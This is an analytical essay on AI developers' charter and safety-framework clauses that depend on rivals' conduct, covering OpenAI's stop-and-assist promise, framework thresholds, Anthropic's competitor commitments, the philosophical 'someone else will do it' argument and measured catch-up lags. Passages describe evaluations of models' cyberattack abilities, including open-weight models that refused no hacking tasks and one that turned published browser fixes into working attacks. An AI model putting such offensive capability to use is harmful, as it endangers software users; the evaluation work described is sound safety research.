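# Clauses in AI developers' charters and safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

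## What a rival-conditioned clause is

A rival-conditioned clause is a provision under which an AI developer's restraint grows, shrinks or ends depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier developers, meaning companies whose AI models are among the most capable in existence. Both have published promises about how they will handle the dangers of their own technology, and these include such clauses. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

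Rival-conditioned clauses appear in charters and safety frameworks. A charter is a short statement of a company's purpose and principles. OpenAI's 2018 charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A safety framework is a longer, more technical document. It is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them.

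Safety frameworks are newer than charters. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put forward the basic idea in 2023. Anthropic published its first framework that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version. One of the people who worked on the idea with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the aim was to get companies to try very hard to have certain protections ready, by having them say publicly that training a certain model without those protections would be unsafe. On this account, the promise can do some good without being ironclad, as long as it would be embarrassing to break.

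### How a safety framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how a safety framework works. OpenAI first chooses the AI capabilities it will track most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. It is looking for risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

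In each area it sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology and chemistry, that means giving real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold when it creates a route to harm with no ready precedent, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

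OpenAI's staff then evaluate the model before its release. They run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses a request on safety grounds, so that the results are close to what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the results are unclear, staff can also run laboratory studies or have outside experts probe the system. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

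If a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI must apply safeguards to reduce its risk. These include refusals, monitoring, limits on access and protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). A model at the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group also considers the risk that other developers' models pose, so competitors already have a small influence at this stage.

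OpenAI slowed its model development in the summer of 2026, citing the state of its own models and defenses, and did not make the pause depend on what any competitor was doing. On August 7 it determined that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this finding, together with a security incident involving another company, Hugging Face, led to the slowdown. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and moved work on Astra into more strictly isolated systems. It released Astra on September 3 with strengthened protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

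The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* follows the same outline, but its requirements for controls are looser. It describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is contained, rather than listing the controls that future models must have. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough to go ahead.

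### Trigger, duty and decision

A rival-conditioned clause has three parts: a trigger, which is a fact about a rival; a resulting change in the developer's obligations; and a decision by someone that the trigger has occurred.

The clause that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025, for example, applies when another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, within limits. OpenAI decides whether to do so, and it must satisfy itself of the facts about its rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That fairly describes where the clause could lead, but the clause itself adjusts the level of safeguards, which OpenAI undertakes to keep above the rival's.

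Other clauses have different kinds of triggers and effects. A trigger can be a forecast instead of an event. In its Charter, OpenAI gives as a typical example that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it does not specify who would estimate that chance. A clause can require the change or only allow it. A developer can also keep the option to act when no clause applies. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to its policy clarifying that it may pause even when none of its conditions about competitors is met.

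A unilateral commitment, by contrast, is a promise of restraint that holds whatever competitors do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026 to meet the company's obligations under Californian and European law, contains one. If the risk remaining after mitigation is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has done more to reduce that risk. Anthropic makes both kinds of promise in a single policy but separates them. The policy lists plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what any other company does, alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone.

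Older promises are harder to classify because many don't mention rivals. Anthropic now describes its previous policy as a commitment to bring its models' absolute risk (the risk a model poses with its safeguards in place, regardless of other developers' models) down to an acceptable level whether or not others did the same. Not everyone agrees about what the early frameworks promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant cited an early formulation in which a developer delays its model until the protections are in place. The participant granted that the wording did not explicitly promise that one company would pause alone, but thought it would be strange to read in an exception for when other groups were not delaying. That seems right as a reading of the words, but a promise that doesn't mention competitors gives no guidance when they become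 the main difficulty.

A company writes a rival-conditioned clause by itself, whereas in an agreement between labs each side accepts an obligation to the other. The rival whose behavior matters has signed nothing and may not know that the condition has been met. In the Charter, OpenAI first makes its own promise to stop competing, then leaves the details of any help to be agreed case by case with the project concerned. In *Our principles*, a newer statement, OpenAI's chief executive expects periods in which the company will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further (Altman, 2026). He is predicting that agreements will be necessary, but the statement has no trigger and creates no duty.

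Developers also have a general right to amend their frameworks, and they use it often. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the company briefs on its risk decisions. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Unlike an amendment, a rival-conditioned clause lets rivals' actions change what the developer must do without changing the text.

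A company can also amend its policy because of its rivals, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. According to thezvi, Anthropic's reason was that, given its competitors, blindly keeping that commitment would not make the world safer. Dropping the commitments was an amendment, while the new appendix that came with it, "Commitments Related to Competitors", is a set of rival-conditioned clauses. Anyone assessing how far a developer has bound itself has to look at both amendments and clauses, because a carefully limited clause gives little assurance if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

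### Four directions

The clauses differ most in which way they push the developer.

The oldest rival-conditioned clause is the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The commitment depends on both the rival's progress and its values, and it requires the fullest restraint possible, since OpenAI would give up the race.

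OpenAI's April 2025 clause works in the opposite direction, allowing weaker safeguards in response to a rival's release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

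Under Anthropic's main commitments, whether it delays depends on its competitors' progress and safety. The commitments apply to what it calls highly capable models, which cross its threshold for automated AI research and development. That is roughly the point at which AI could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls this a very high bar. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay, if necessary, when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither commitment requires it to delay when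 a careless competitor is close behind, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the commitments do not cover.

Finally, a clause can raise a developer's standards to match a better rival's. If a competitor has put in place a clearly superior protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". It does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime, so this clause requires less than the commitments to delay. But it could apply much sooner, because it does not require a highly capable model to exist.

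### The texts from 2018 to 2026

Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's 2018 Charter with the principles that Altman published in April 2026, which do not contain the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI kept the Charter on its website. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its April 2025 framework. OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version by early December, so the clause on lower safeguards remains in place for now.

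| Date | Text | Bearing on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Charter, OpenAI | OpenAI promises to yield to a safer project close to AGI |
| September 19, 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, Anthropic | First version of Anthropic's framework |
| December 18, 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI | First version of OpenAI's framework; by Fortune's account, no release above "medium" risk |
| October 15, 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0, Anthropic | Anthropic keeps its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
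| April 15, 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2, OpenAI | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| February 24, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, Anthropic | Complete rewrite, with an appendix of commitments related to competitors |
| April 2, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1, Anthropic | Anthropic clarifies that it may pause even where those commitments do not apply |
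| April 26, 2026 | Our principles, Altman | No stop-and-assist clause; periods of collaboration expected |
| May 28, 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI | A rule on unacceptable risk that does not turn on rivals |
| July 8, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, Anthropic | Anthropic revises the threshold that defines a highly capable model |
| August 18, 2026 | Pacing model development, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it will change the Preparedness Framework |

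### Adopting the argument or answering it

Most of these texts are based on the replacement argument, which is that one lab's restraint achieves little because others will do what it declines to do. A stronger form of the argument is that restraint does harm because it leaves the lead to whoever is least careful.

Anthropic gives a version of the stronger form as its reason for the 2026 rewrite. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. OpenAI comes close to the milder form when it says that a rival's release without safeguards would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk.

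Rival-conditioned clauses fall somewhere between accepting the replacement argument and rejecting it. A company that accepted it entirely could decline to hold back, and one that rejected it entirely could make promises that stood whatever anyone else did, so neither would need conditions. It is not obvious whether the clauses reflect the argument or respond to it, because they apply in different circumstances. A promise to delay while in the lead applies when nobody is ready to step in, which is where the argument is weakest, while permission to lower safeguards once a rival has released a dangerous system applies where it is strongest.

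## The argument that restraint is pointless because rivals will fill the gap

Suppose a lab has built a model that could help people break into computer networks, and it has to decide whether to release it. According to the replacement argument, holding the model back would achieve little. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can build and release something similar.
2. They will do so if this lab does not.
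3. The result will be no safer in their hands.
4. The lab's restraint has no other good effect.

The first two premises are easy to confuse, but a rival may be able to do something and still choose not to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that nations should rush to build AGI first, relies on this difference when it argues that no country urgently needs to race if other countries do not plan to build AGI rapidly. The fourth premise often goes unstated, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

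People draw three conclusions from this reasoning. The first is futility, meaning that the harm comes anyway, so the lab gives up revenue and protects nobody. The second is perversity, meaning that restraint makes things worse because less careful labs take the lead. This needs a stronger third premise, that the model will be more dangerous in rivals' hands. The third is lost influence, meaning that a lab that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most capable models or help shape the rules. This is a side effect of restraint that could arise even if rivals never filled the whole gap. Anthropic's reason for its 2026 rewrite combined perversity with lost influence.

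The three versions of the argument need different replies. For example, evidence that rivals are slow to catch up counts against the claim that restraint is futile, but a lab that holds back could still lose customers and staff while its rivals catch up.

### Glover's scientist and Williams's chemist

The classic discussion of the argument is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that this would excuse almost anything, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Most people would not take the excuse seriously in those cases. But he thinks anyone who judges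 actions mainly by their consequences will find it hard to answer, because the outcome is the same either way.

Glover separates this from a weaker argument, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. Their consciences trouble them, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if it is too small to notice. A lab that describes its model as a small addition to a large existing danger is making the same excuse as the bandits. The scientist's claim is different, because he thinks the total will not change at all.

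Glover doesn't think it helps to respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The full description of the scientist's act is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and asking what would happen if everyone did that leads back to the original answer. Leaving other people's behavior out of the description can be dangerous. A country in a military standoff might conclude that it ought to disarm, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did. This is a real difficulty for unilateral commitments. But *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), discussing companies that might mistreat emulated human brains, describes the competitive excuse as self-fulfilling, since companies that act on it create the competition they fear.

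Glover himself disputes the fourth premise. The scientist could look for more useful research that the other applicants might never do. If he refuses on principle, he may influence his colleagues slightly, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work slowly, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also thinks we often underestimate effects that feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, summarizes his position: an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but many actions that seem to make none have further effects that can make them wrong. Glover admits that side effects won't always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might still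 have good reason to accept.

Bernard Williams, another philosopher, had published a harder case in 1973. *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference* (Rendall, 2015) retells the story of George, a young chemist whose struggle to find work is putting his family under severe strain. A colleague offers to get him a post in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague answers that the post will otherwise go to a less scrupulous researcher, who will probably make more progress than George would. This is the perversity version of the argument, because George's refusal would lead to more weapons research, not the same amount.

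Williams thought morality should leave more room for integrity and for the part a person's own decision plays in bringing something about. One way to develop this is to argue from complicity that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong, even if someone else would have stepped in. Glover calls a version of this argument the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him.

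Glover's main objection is that when a person refuses to do something he finds wrong, others often suffer for it. He takes up another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free the other nineteen if a visiting foreigner shoots one. Williams said only that it was not obvious the visitor should accept. He argued that people who treat their moral revulsion as mere discomfort lose their integrity. Glover replies that people can examine a feeling, find that it conflicts with their other convictions and set it aside without losing their integrity. He also points out that the Solzhenitsyn principle depends on a disputed distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Glover thinks we can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot and still believe that he made the wrong decision.

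An AI company could use the complicity reply to defend a unilateral commitment not to release a model. At most, though, the reply shows that the company would not be the one responsible for any severe harm. It gives no reason to think that the commitment would reduce the risk of that harm, which is what safety frameworks are meant to do.

Rendall offers another answer, for people who do care about outcomes. Even if George's victims would have suffered just as much without him, he earns a salary from work that wrongs them, and he ought not to keep all of it. Rendall applies this to rich countries that justify their carbon emissions by saying that poorer countries would emit more if rich ones cut back. He argues that these rich countries profit from an injustice and should make up for it with vigorous action on climate change. By the same reasoning, a lab that released a dangerous model because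 a rival was about to should spend some of the proceeds on reducing the danger. This doesn't challenge the release itself, but it removes some of the lab's incentive to believe that restraint is pointless.

### The argument at OpenAI's founding

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through some kind of nonprofit and would support all regulation. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to remove its nonprofit's control over the business, quotes the email.

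The email assumes the first two premises and replaces the third with a judgment about Google. *Not for Private Gain* says the founders believed that a commercial company answerable to its shareholders must not be the one to build what might be the most powerful technology ever. Their reasoning was therefore closest to the perversity version of the argument. The lost-influence version appears three years later in the Charter, where OpenAI writes that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

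George was considering an existing post that only one person could fill, whereas Altman was proposing a new laboratory, which would not remove Google from the field. The letter describes DeepMind, which Google owned, as the only major company at the time that was explicitly trying to build AGI. A second lab might build AGI first, but it would also add a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between labs, finds that in its calibrated cases total risk rises as labs join the race, even where each lab puts a smaller share of its computing power into research. "It will happen anyway" is therefore a weaker reason for entering a race than for staying in one, since the new entrant changes how the race goes.

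### A formula for what restraint achieves

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on each premise. Let *h* be the harm that a lab's release would do. If the lab holds back, rivals replace a share *r* of that harm, and their version is *k* times as harmful as the lab's own. With the release, the harm is *h*. Without it, the harm is *hrk*. Restraint averts the difference, plus *e*, which stands for every side effect and is positive when the effects are good:

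harm averted = *h*(1 − *rk*) + *e*

The table sets *h* at 10. The other numbers are illustrative.

| *r* | *k* | *e* | Harm averted | What the case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Futility |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Incomplete replacement by an equally careful rival |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | −2 | Perversity |
| 0.8 | 1 | −3 | −1 | Lost influence |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | A careless rival, outweighed by good side effects |

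Restraint is strictly futile only if *rk* equals exactly 1 and the side effects add up to nothing, which would be a coincidence. Leaving side effects aside, restraint does harm only if *rk* is greater than 1. This means the rivals' version must be more than 1.25 times as harmful as the lab's if they replace 80% of the harm, and more than twice as harmful if they replace half.

The climate debate has the same structure and has produced more evidence on *r*. In the 1990s, opponents of the Kyoto Protocol in the US Senate argued that developing countries would make up every ton of emissions that rich countries cut, "and then some", which means that *rk* is above 1. Rendall accepts full replacement for the sake of argument but calls the premise dubious, since many studies suggest that only a minority of emissions move elsewhere. The figure for AI could be much higher, because software spreads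 more easily than aluminum smelters do. Still, the climate evidence is a reason not to assume that replacement is complete just because some replacement is certain.

It is also easy to overestimate *r* by including harm that rivals would do in either case. George keeps the other chemist out of the weapons job by taking it, but an AI lab's release rarely shuts out a competitor. If a rival will publish its own model regardless, the harm that model would do even if the first lab also released one doesn't count toward *r*. Only harm that shifts to the rival's model when the first lab holds back counts, such as attacks by people who would otherwise have used the first lab's model.

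The perversity argument, that restraint makes things worse, is harder to establish for misuse. An attacker who can download a model with no safeguards will probably prefer it even when a well-guarded one is available, so the careful lab's restraint did not cause that choice. The argument is more plausible over a longer period. A careless lab might win customers, money and staff because a careful one held back, then use them to build more dangerous models than it otherwise could have.

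### How fast rivals catch up

Events in April 2026 tested whether rivals can match a capability that one lab withholds. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in cyberattack ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen, and Anthropic did not make the model generally available. By the end of the month, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at a similar level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a complex simulated attack on a company's network, although the network had no active defenses. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

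GPT-5.5 did not fully match Mythos Preview. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also finished a second simulation that no model had solved before. The episode is strong evidence that a close rival can quickly match a withheld capability. It is weak evidence about how rivals respond to restraint, because OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-5.5 whatever Anthropic did.

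Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, take longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with earlier closed models, which are available only through their developers. The Chinese company Z.ai released one of the two, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. On 70 short tests of particular hacking skills, it did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to a model almost seven months older. The lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

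Other measurements give a similar range, but the results depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months on its general capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2026 estimate for cyber abilities alone was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may make rivals look closer than they are.

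Test scores are another measure of the gap. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot on tests that included turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

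Three months later Moonshot limited the hacking ability of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training and aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". At least one rival has therefore chosen to hold back, contrary to the second premise. But this aim covers only the frontier, so Moonshot remains free to release abilities that other labs' models already have. It may keep a capability out of its open models only until a competitor sells it.

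The leaders' own releases may also help rivals catch up. Rivals can train their models on the answers of a more capable one, a technique known as distillation, but only if people outside the lab can use that model. Most of these lags are measured from the release of a closed model, so they may understate how long rivals would need to match one that its developer kept to itself.

### What a few months are worth

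A lag can be converted into a value for *r*. Suppose the 10 units of harm would arrive evenly over 20 months, and rivals match the model completely once they catch up. If catching up takes four months, they replace the harm of the remaining 16, so *r* is 0.8, and restraint averts 2 units when the rivals are equally careful. If it takes seven months, *r* is 0.65, and restraint averts 3.5 units. When the rivals' version is 1.5 times as harmful, restraint adds 2 units of harm with the four-month lag but averts a quarter of a unit with the seven-month lag.

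The 20-month period is an assumption, and it matters as much as the lag. If the same harm were spread over ten years, a six-month delay would avert only half a unit, even if the rivals were no worse. Delay helps most when the danger is greatest at the start, before people have had time to adapt, as is often the case with cyberattacks. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Preventing later harm in this way is a good side effect, and belongs in *e*.

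When a developer delays releasing an AI model, defenders still have to use the extra time well. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A delay does little good if attackers can use published fixes to find the flaws. The case for delay is different for biological weapons, because a software update cannot make people immune to them.

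The third premise, that a rival's version will be no safer, depends on which rival fills the gap. The developer of a closed model such as GPT-5.5 can monitor its use, ban abusers and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses those options. AISI's testers met little resistance from the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other one they tested, occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks it was given.

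These findings suggest that a withheld capability tends to become available elsewhere in two stages. A closed competitor may offer something similar within weeks, with its own safeguards, so *k* is close to 1. An open-weight version follows some months later, and its *k* could be well above 1. At least in cybersecurity, most of what a single lab can gain by waiting comes before the open-weight version is released.

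### Side effects in both directions

The remaining term, *e*, is the hardest to measure and can easily be the largest. Some of the effects are good. A lab that holds back can put the staff and computing power it frees up into safeguards. It can also ask for regulation without the embarrassment that Rendall expects countries to face if they keep polluting while demanding sacrifices from others.

Rendall concedes that when industry moves elsewhere, the countries that exercise restraint are likely to lose resources and power to those with fewer scruples. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines the AI industry's version of this worry, that a lab which slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. In its model, three racing labs get through what the paper calls the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Much of the difference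 comes from competition for commercial leadership. The model doesn't measure the real strength of this pressure, which the paper sets so that racing labs devote half of their computing power to research. The 69-month figure also assumes a rule that covers all three labs, so it doesn't estimate what one lab could gain by slowing down alone.

Whether lost influence is a good reason to release a model therefore depends on how much influence the lab would lose and what it would have done with that influence. A leading lab might lose very little by briefly delaying one release, but during a long pause it could lose the researchers and revenue that its safety work depends on. The argument also holds only if a lab that keeps its position uses it for safety, and staying in the lead takes money and attention that could have gone to safety work.

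Rendall also cautions that even if taking the job is for the best, George can't be sure of that, and he should distrust his own motives for thinking so. The same caution applies to an AI company deciding whether to hold back. It has to estimate *r*, *k* and *e*, often with little information about its rivals' unreleased models. High estimates of *r* and *k* favor going ahead, which also brings in revenue.

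## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a safer project

OpenAI included the stop-and-assist clause in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. The clause rests on the idea that a developer sacrifices no safety by leaving work to another lab that would do it at least as safely. In the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development will become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Under the clause, OpenAI would leave the race so that the leading project has less reason to rush.

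### The conditions on the rival

The clause covers a "project", which is broader than a company. A government program or a university consortium could qualify.

The project has to be "value-aligned", a term that OpenAI does not define. The best guide is the rest of the Charter, where OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". A value-aligned project is presumably one with similar aims. A strict reader could exclude any company that answers to shareholders, the objection that OpenAI's founders had to Google. But OpenAI now has shareholders too, so it would not meet that standard itself.

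OpenAI doesn't define "safety-conscious" either. Taken literally, the term sets a low bar, because people can worry about safety without being good at it. OpenAI wrote the clause five years before the first safety frameworks, so it had no published thresholds to refer to. Both terms also describe the rival without comparing it to OpenAI. A rival could therefore meet both conditions and still be a little less careful than OpenAI, although people usually summarize the clause as a promise to yield to a safer project.

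The project must also come "close to building AGI before we do". This could mean that the rival is likely to finish first, or that it gets close while OpenAI is still some way off. Under the second reading, OpenAI could avoid the obligation by keeping up with the rival. The first reading fits the clause's purpose better, because two labs are most likely to cut corners on safety when both are close to AGI.

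In OpenAI's sample trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, "success" could mean building AGI at all or building it first. Suppose OpenAI and two careful rivals are evenly matched, and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals meet the condition on the first reading but not on the second, because three equal competitors can't each have more than a one-in-three chance of being first. On the second reading, no rival in an even race could meet the sample trigger, although the clause is supposed to prevent that kind of race.

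### What OpenAI would have to do

The charter does not specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, so OpenAI's own leaders would have to judge another organization's values, safety work and unpublished progress. They would probably need to be very sure before deciding that a rival qualified, because OpenAI would then have to stop competing.

At its broadest, "stop competing" could mean that OpenAI would withdraw ChatGPT and close its business. More narrowly, it could mean that OpenAI would stop trying to build AGI but keep selling its existing models. OpenAI's stated worry is about late-stage AGI development, which supports the narrower reading, and income from those sales could pay for its help to the other project. However, a company that keeps its customers and computing power can easily start racing again, so the people running the leading project might not feel able to slow down.

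OpenAI leaves the details of its assistance to case-by-case agreements. It could share safety research, lend staff, hand over computing power or merge with the rival. Tech Brew describes a "merge and assist" clause under which OpenAI would donate its resources to the rival, but the Charter's text does not mention a merger.

A rival might refuse OpenAI's help because it distrusts OpenAI or fears that competition authorities would object to the two working together. The promise to stop competing doesn't depend on an agreement, so the natural reading is that OpenAI would have to stop even if the rival refused. OpenAI could reply that it can't work out the specifics of an agreement with an unwilling partner, and that without an agreement the clause never takes effect. A rival's refusal would then release OpenAI from its promise to stop competing, even though OpenAI can keep that promise without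 the rival's cooperation.

The clause is written for one rival. If there were two, OpenAI could stop competing with both but would have to choose which to help, and giving one a lot of computing power might push the other to go faster. OpenAI could instead offer both the same safety research. That would be fairer and less likely to speed up the race, but much less than the Charter seems to promise.

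### Turning the replacement argument around

The scientist in Glover's example takes the weapons job because somebody else will do it if he refuses. OpenAI's clause draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that OpenAI doesn't need to build AGI if somebody careful will build it anyway. It can conclude this because its Charter says it will "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same point in a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

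In the formula from the previous section, restraint averts *h*(1 − *rk*) + *e*. Suppose a careful rival would replace everything OpenAI would have done (*r* = 1) with 60% of the harm (*k* = 0.6). If OpenAI's work would have caused 10 units of harm (*h* = 10), stepping aside averts 4 units before any side effects. Stepping aside is safe here because full replacement means the world still gets the benefits of AGI, although full replacement normally makes restraint look pointless.

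If the rival is slightly less careful than OpenAI, with *k* at 1.1, stepping aside adds 1 unit of harm. It is still worthwhile if a calmer race prevents more harm than that, which is presumably why the clause doesn't require the rival to be safer than OpenAI. Assisting the rival also partly answers the worry about lost influence, because a lab that helps the leading project may still have some say in how that project handles safety, and much more than if it simply withdrew.

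All of this depends on the rival being careful. If the leading lab is careless, the clause doesn't apply, and OpenAI falls back on its general commitment to stay at the cutting edge. The perversity argument is most persuasive in this situation, and the Charter contains no answer to it. The table applies the clause to five cases, all involving rivals close to AGI.

| Situation | What the clause requires of OpenAI |
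|---|---|
| A careful rival is clearly ahead | Stop competing and help |
| A careful rival is level with OpenAI | Unclear, because of "before we do" |
| Two careful rivals are ahead | Stop competing, with no rule for choosing whom to help |
| A careless rival is ahead | Nothing |
| A careless rival leads, a careful one is second and OpenAI is third | Probably stop competing with the careful rival and help it |

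In the last case the clause could do a lot of good, because a careful lab with OpenAI's resources behind it might overtake the careless one. But the race would continue, with OpenAI's staff now helping the careful lab, and the clause might never create the time for safety precautions that it is meant to provide.

The gap also lets OpenAI avoid its promise, because it never has to yield to a rival it considers careless, and competitors rarely think highly of each other's safety work. OpenAI's 2025 provision on safeguards covers careless rivals, but it responds to them by letting OpenAI lower its own requirements.

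### Amodei and the Microsoft deal

Within about a year of the Charter, in 2019, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, an investor that had no interest in seeing it step aside. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes an account of the negotiations from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing that June, Amodei found that it now contained a provision letting Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

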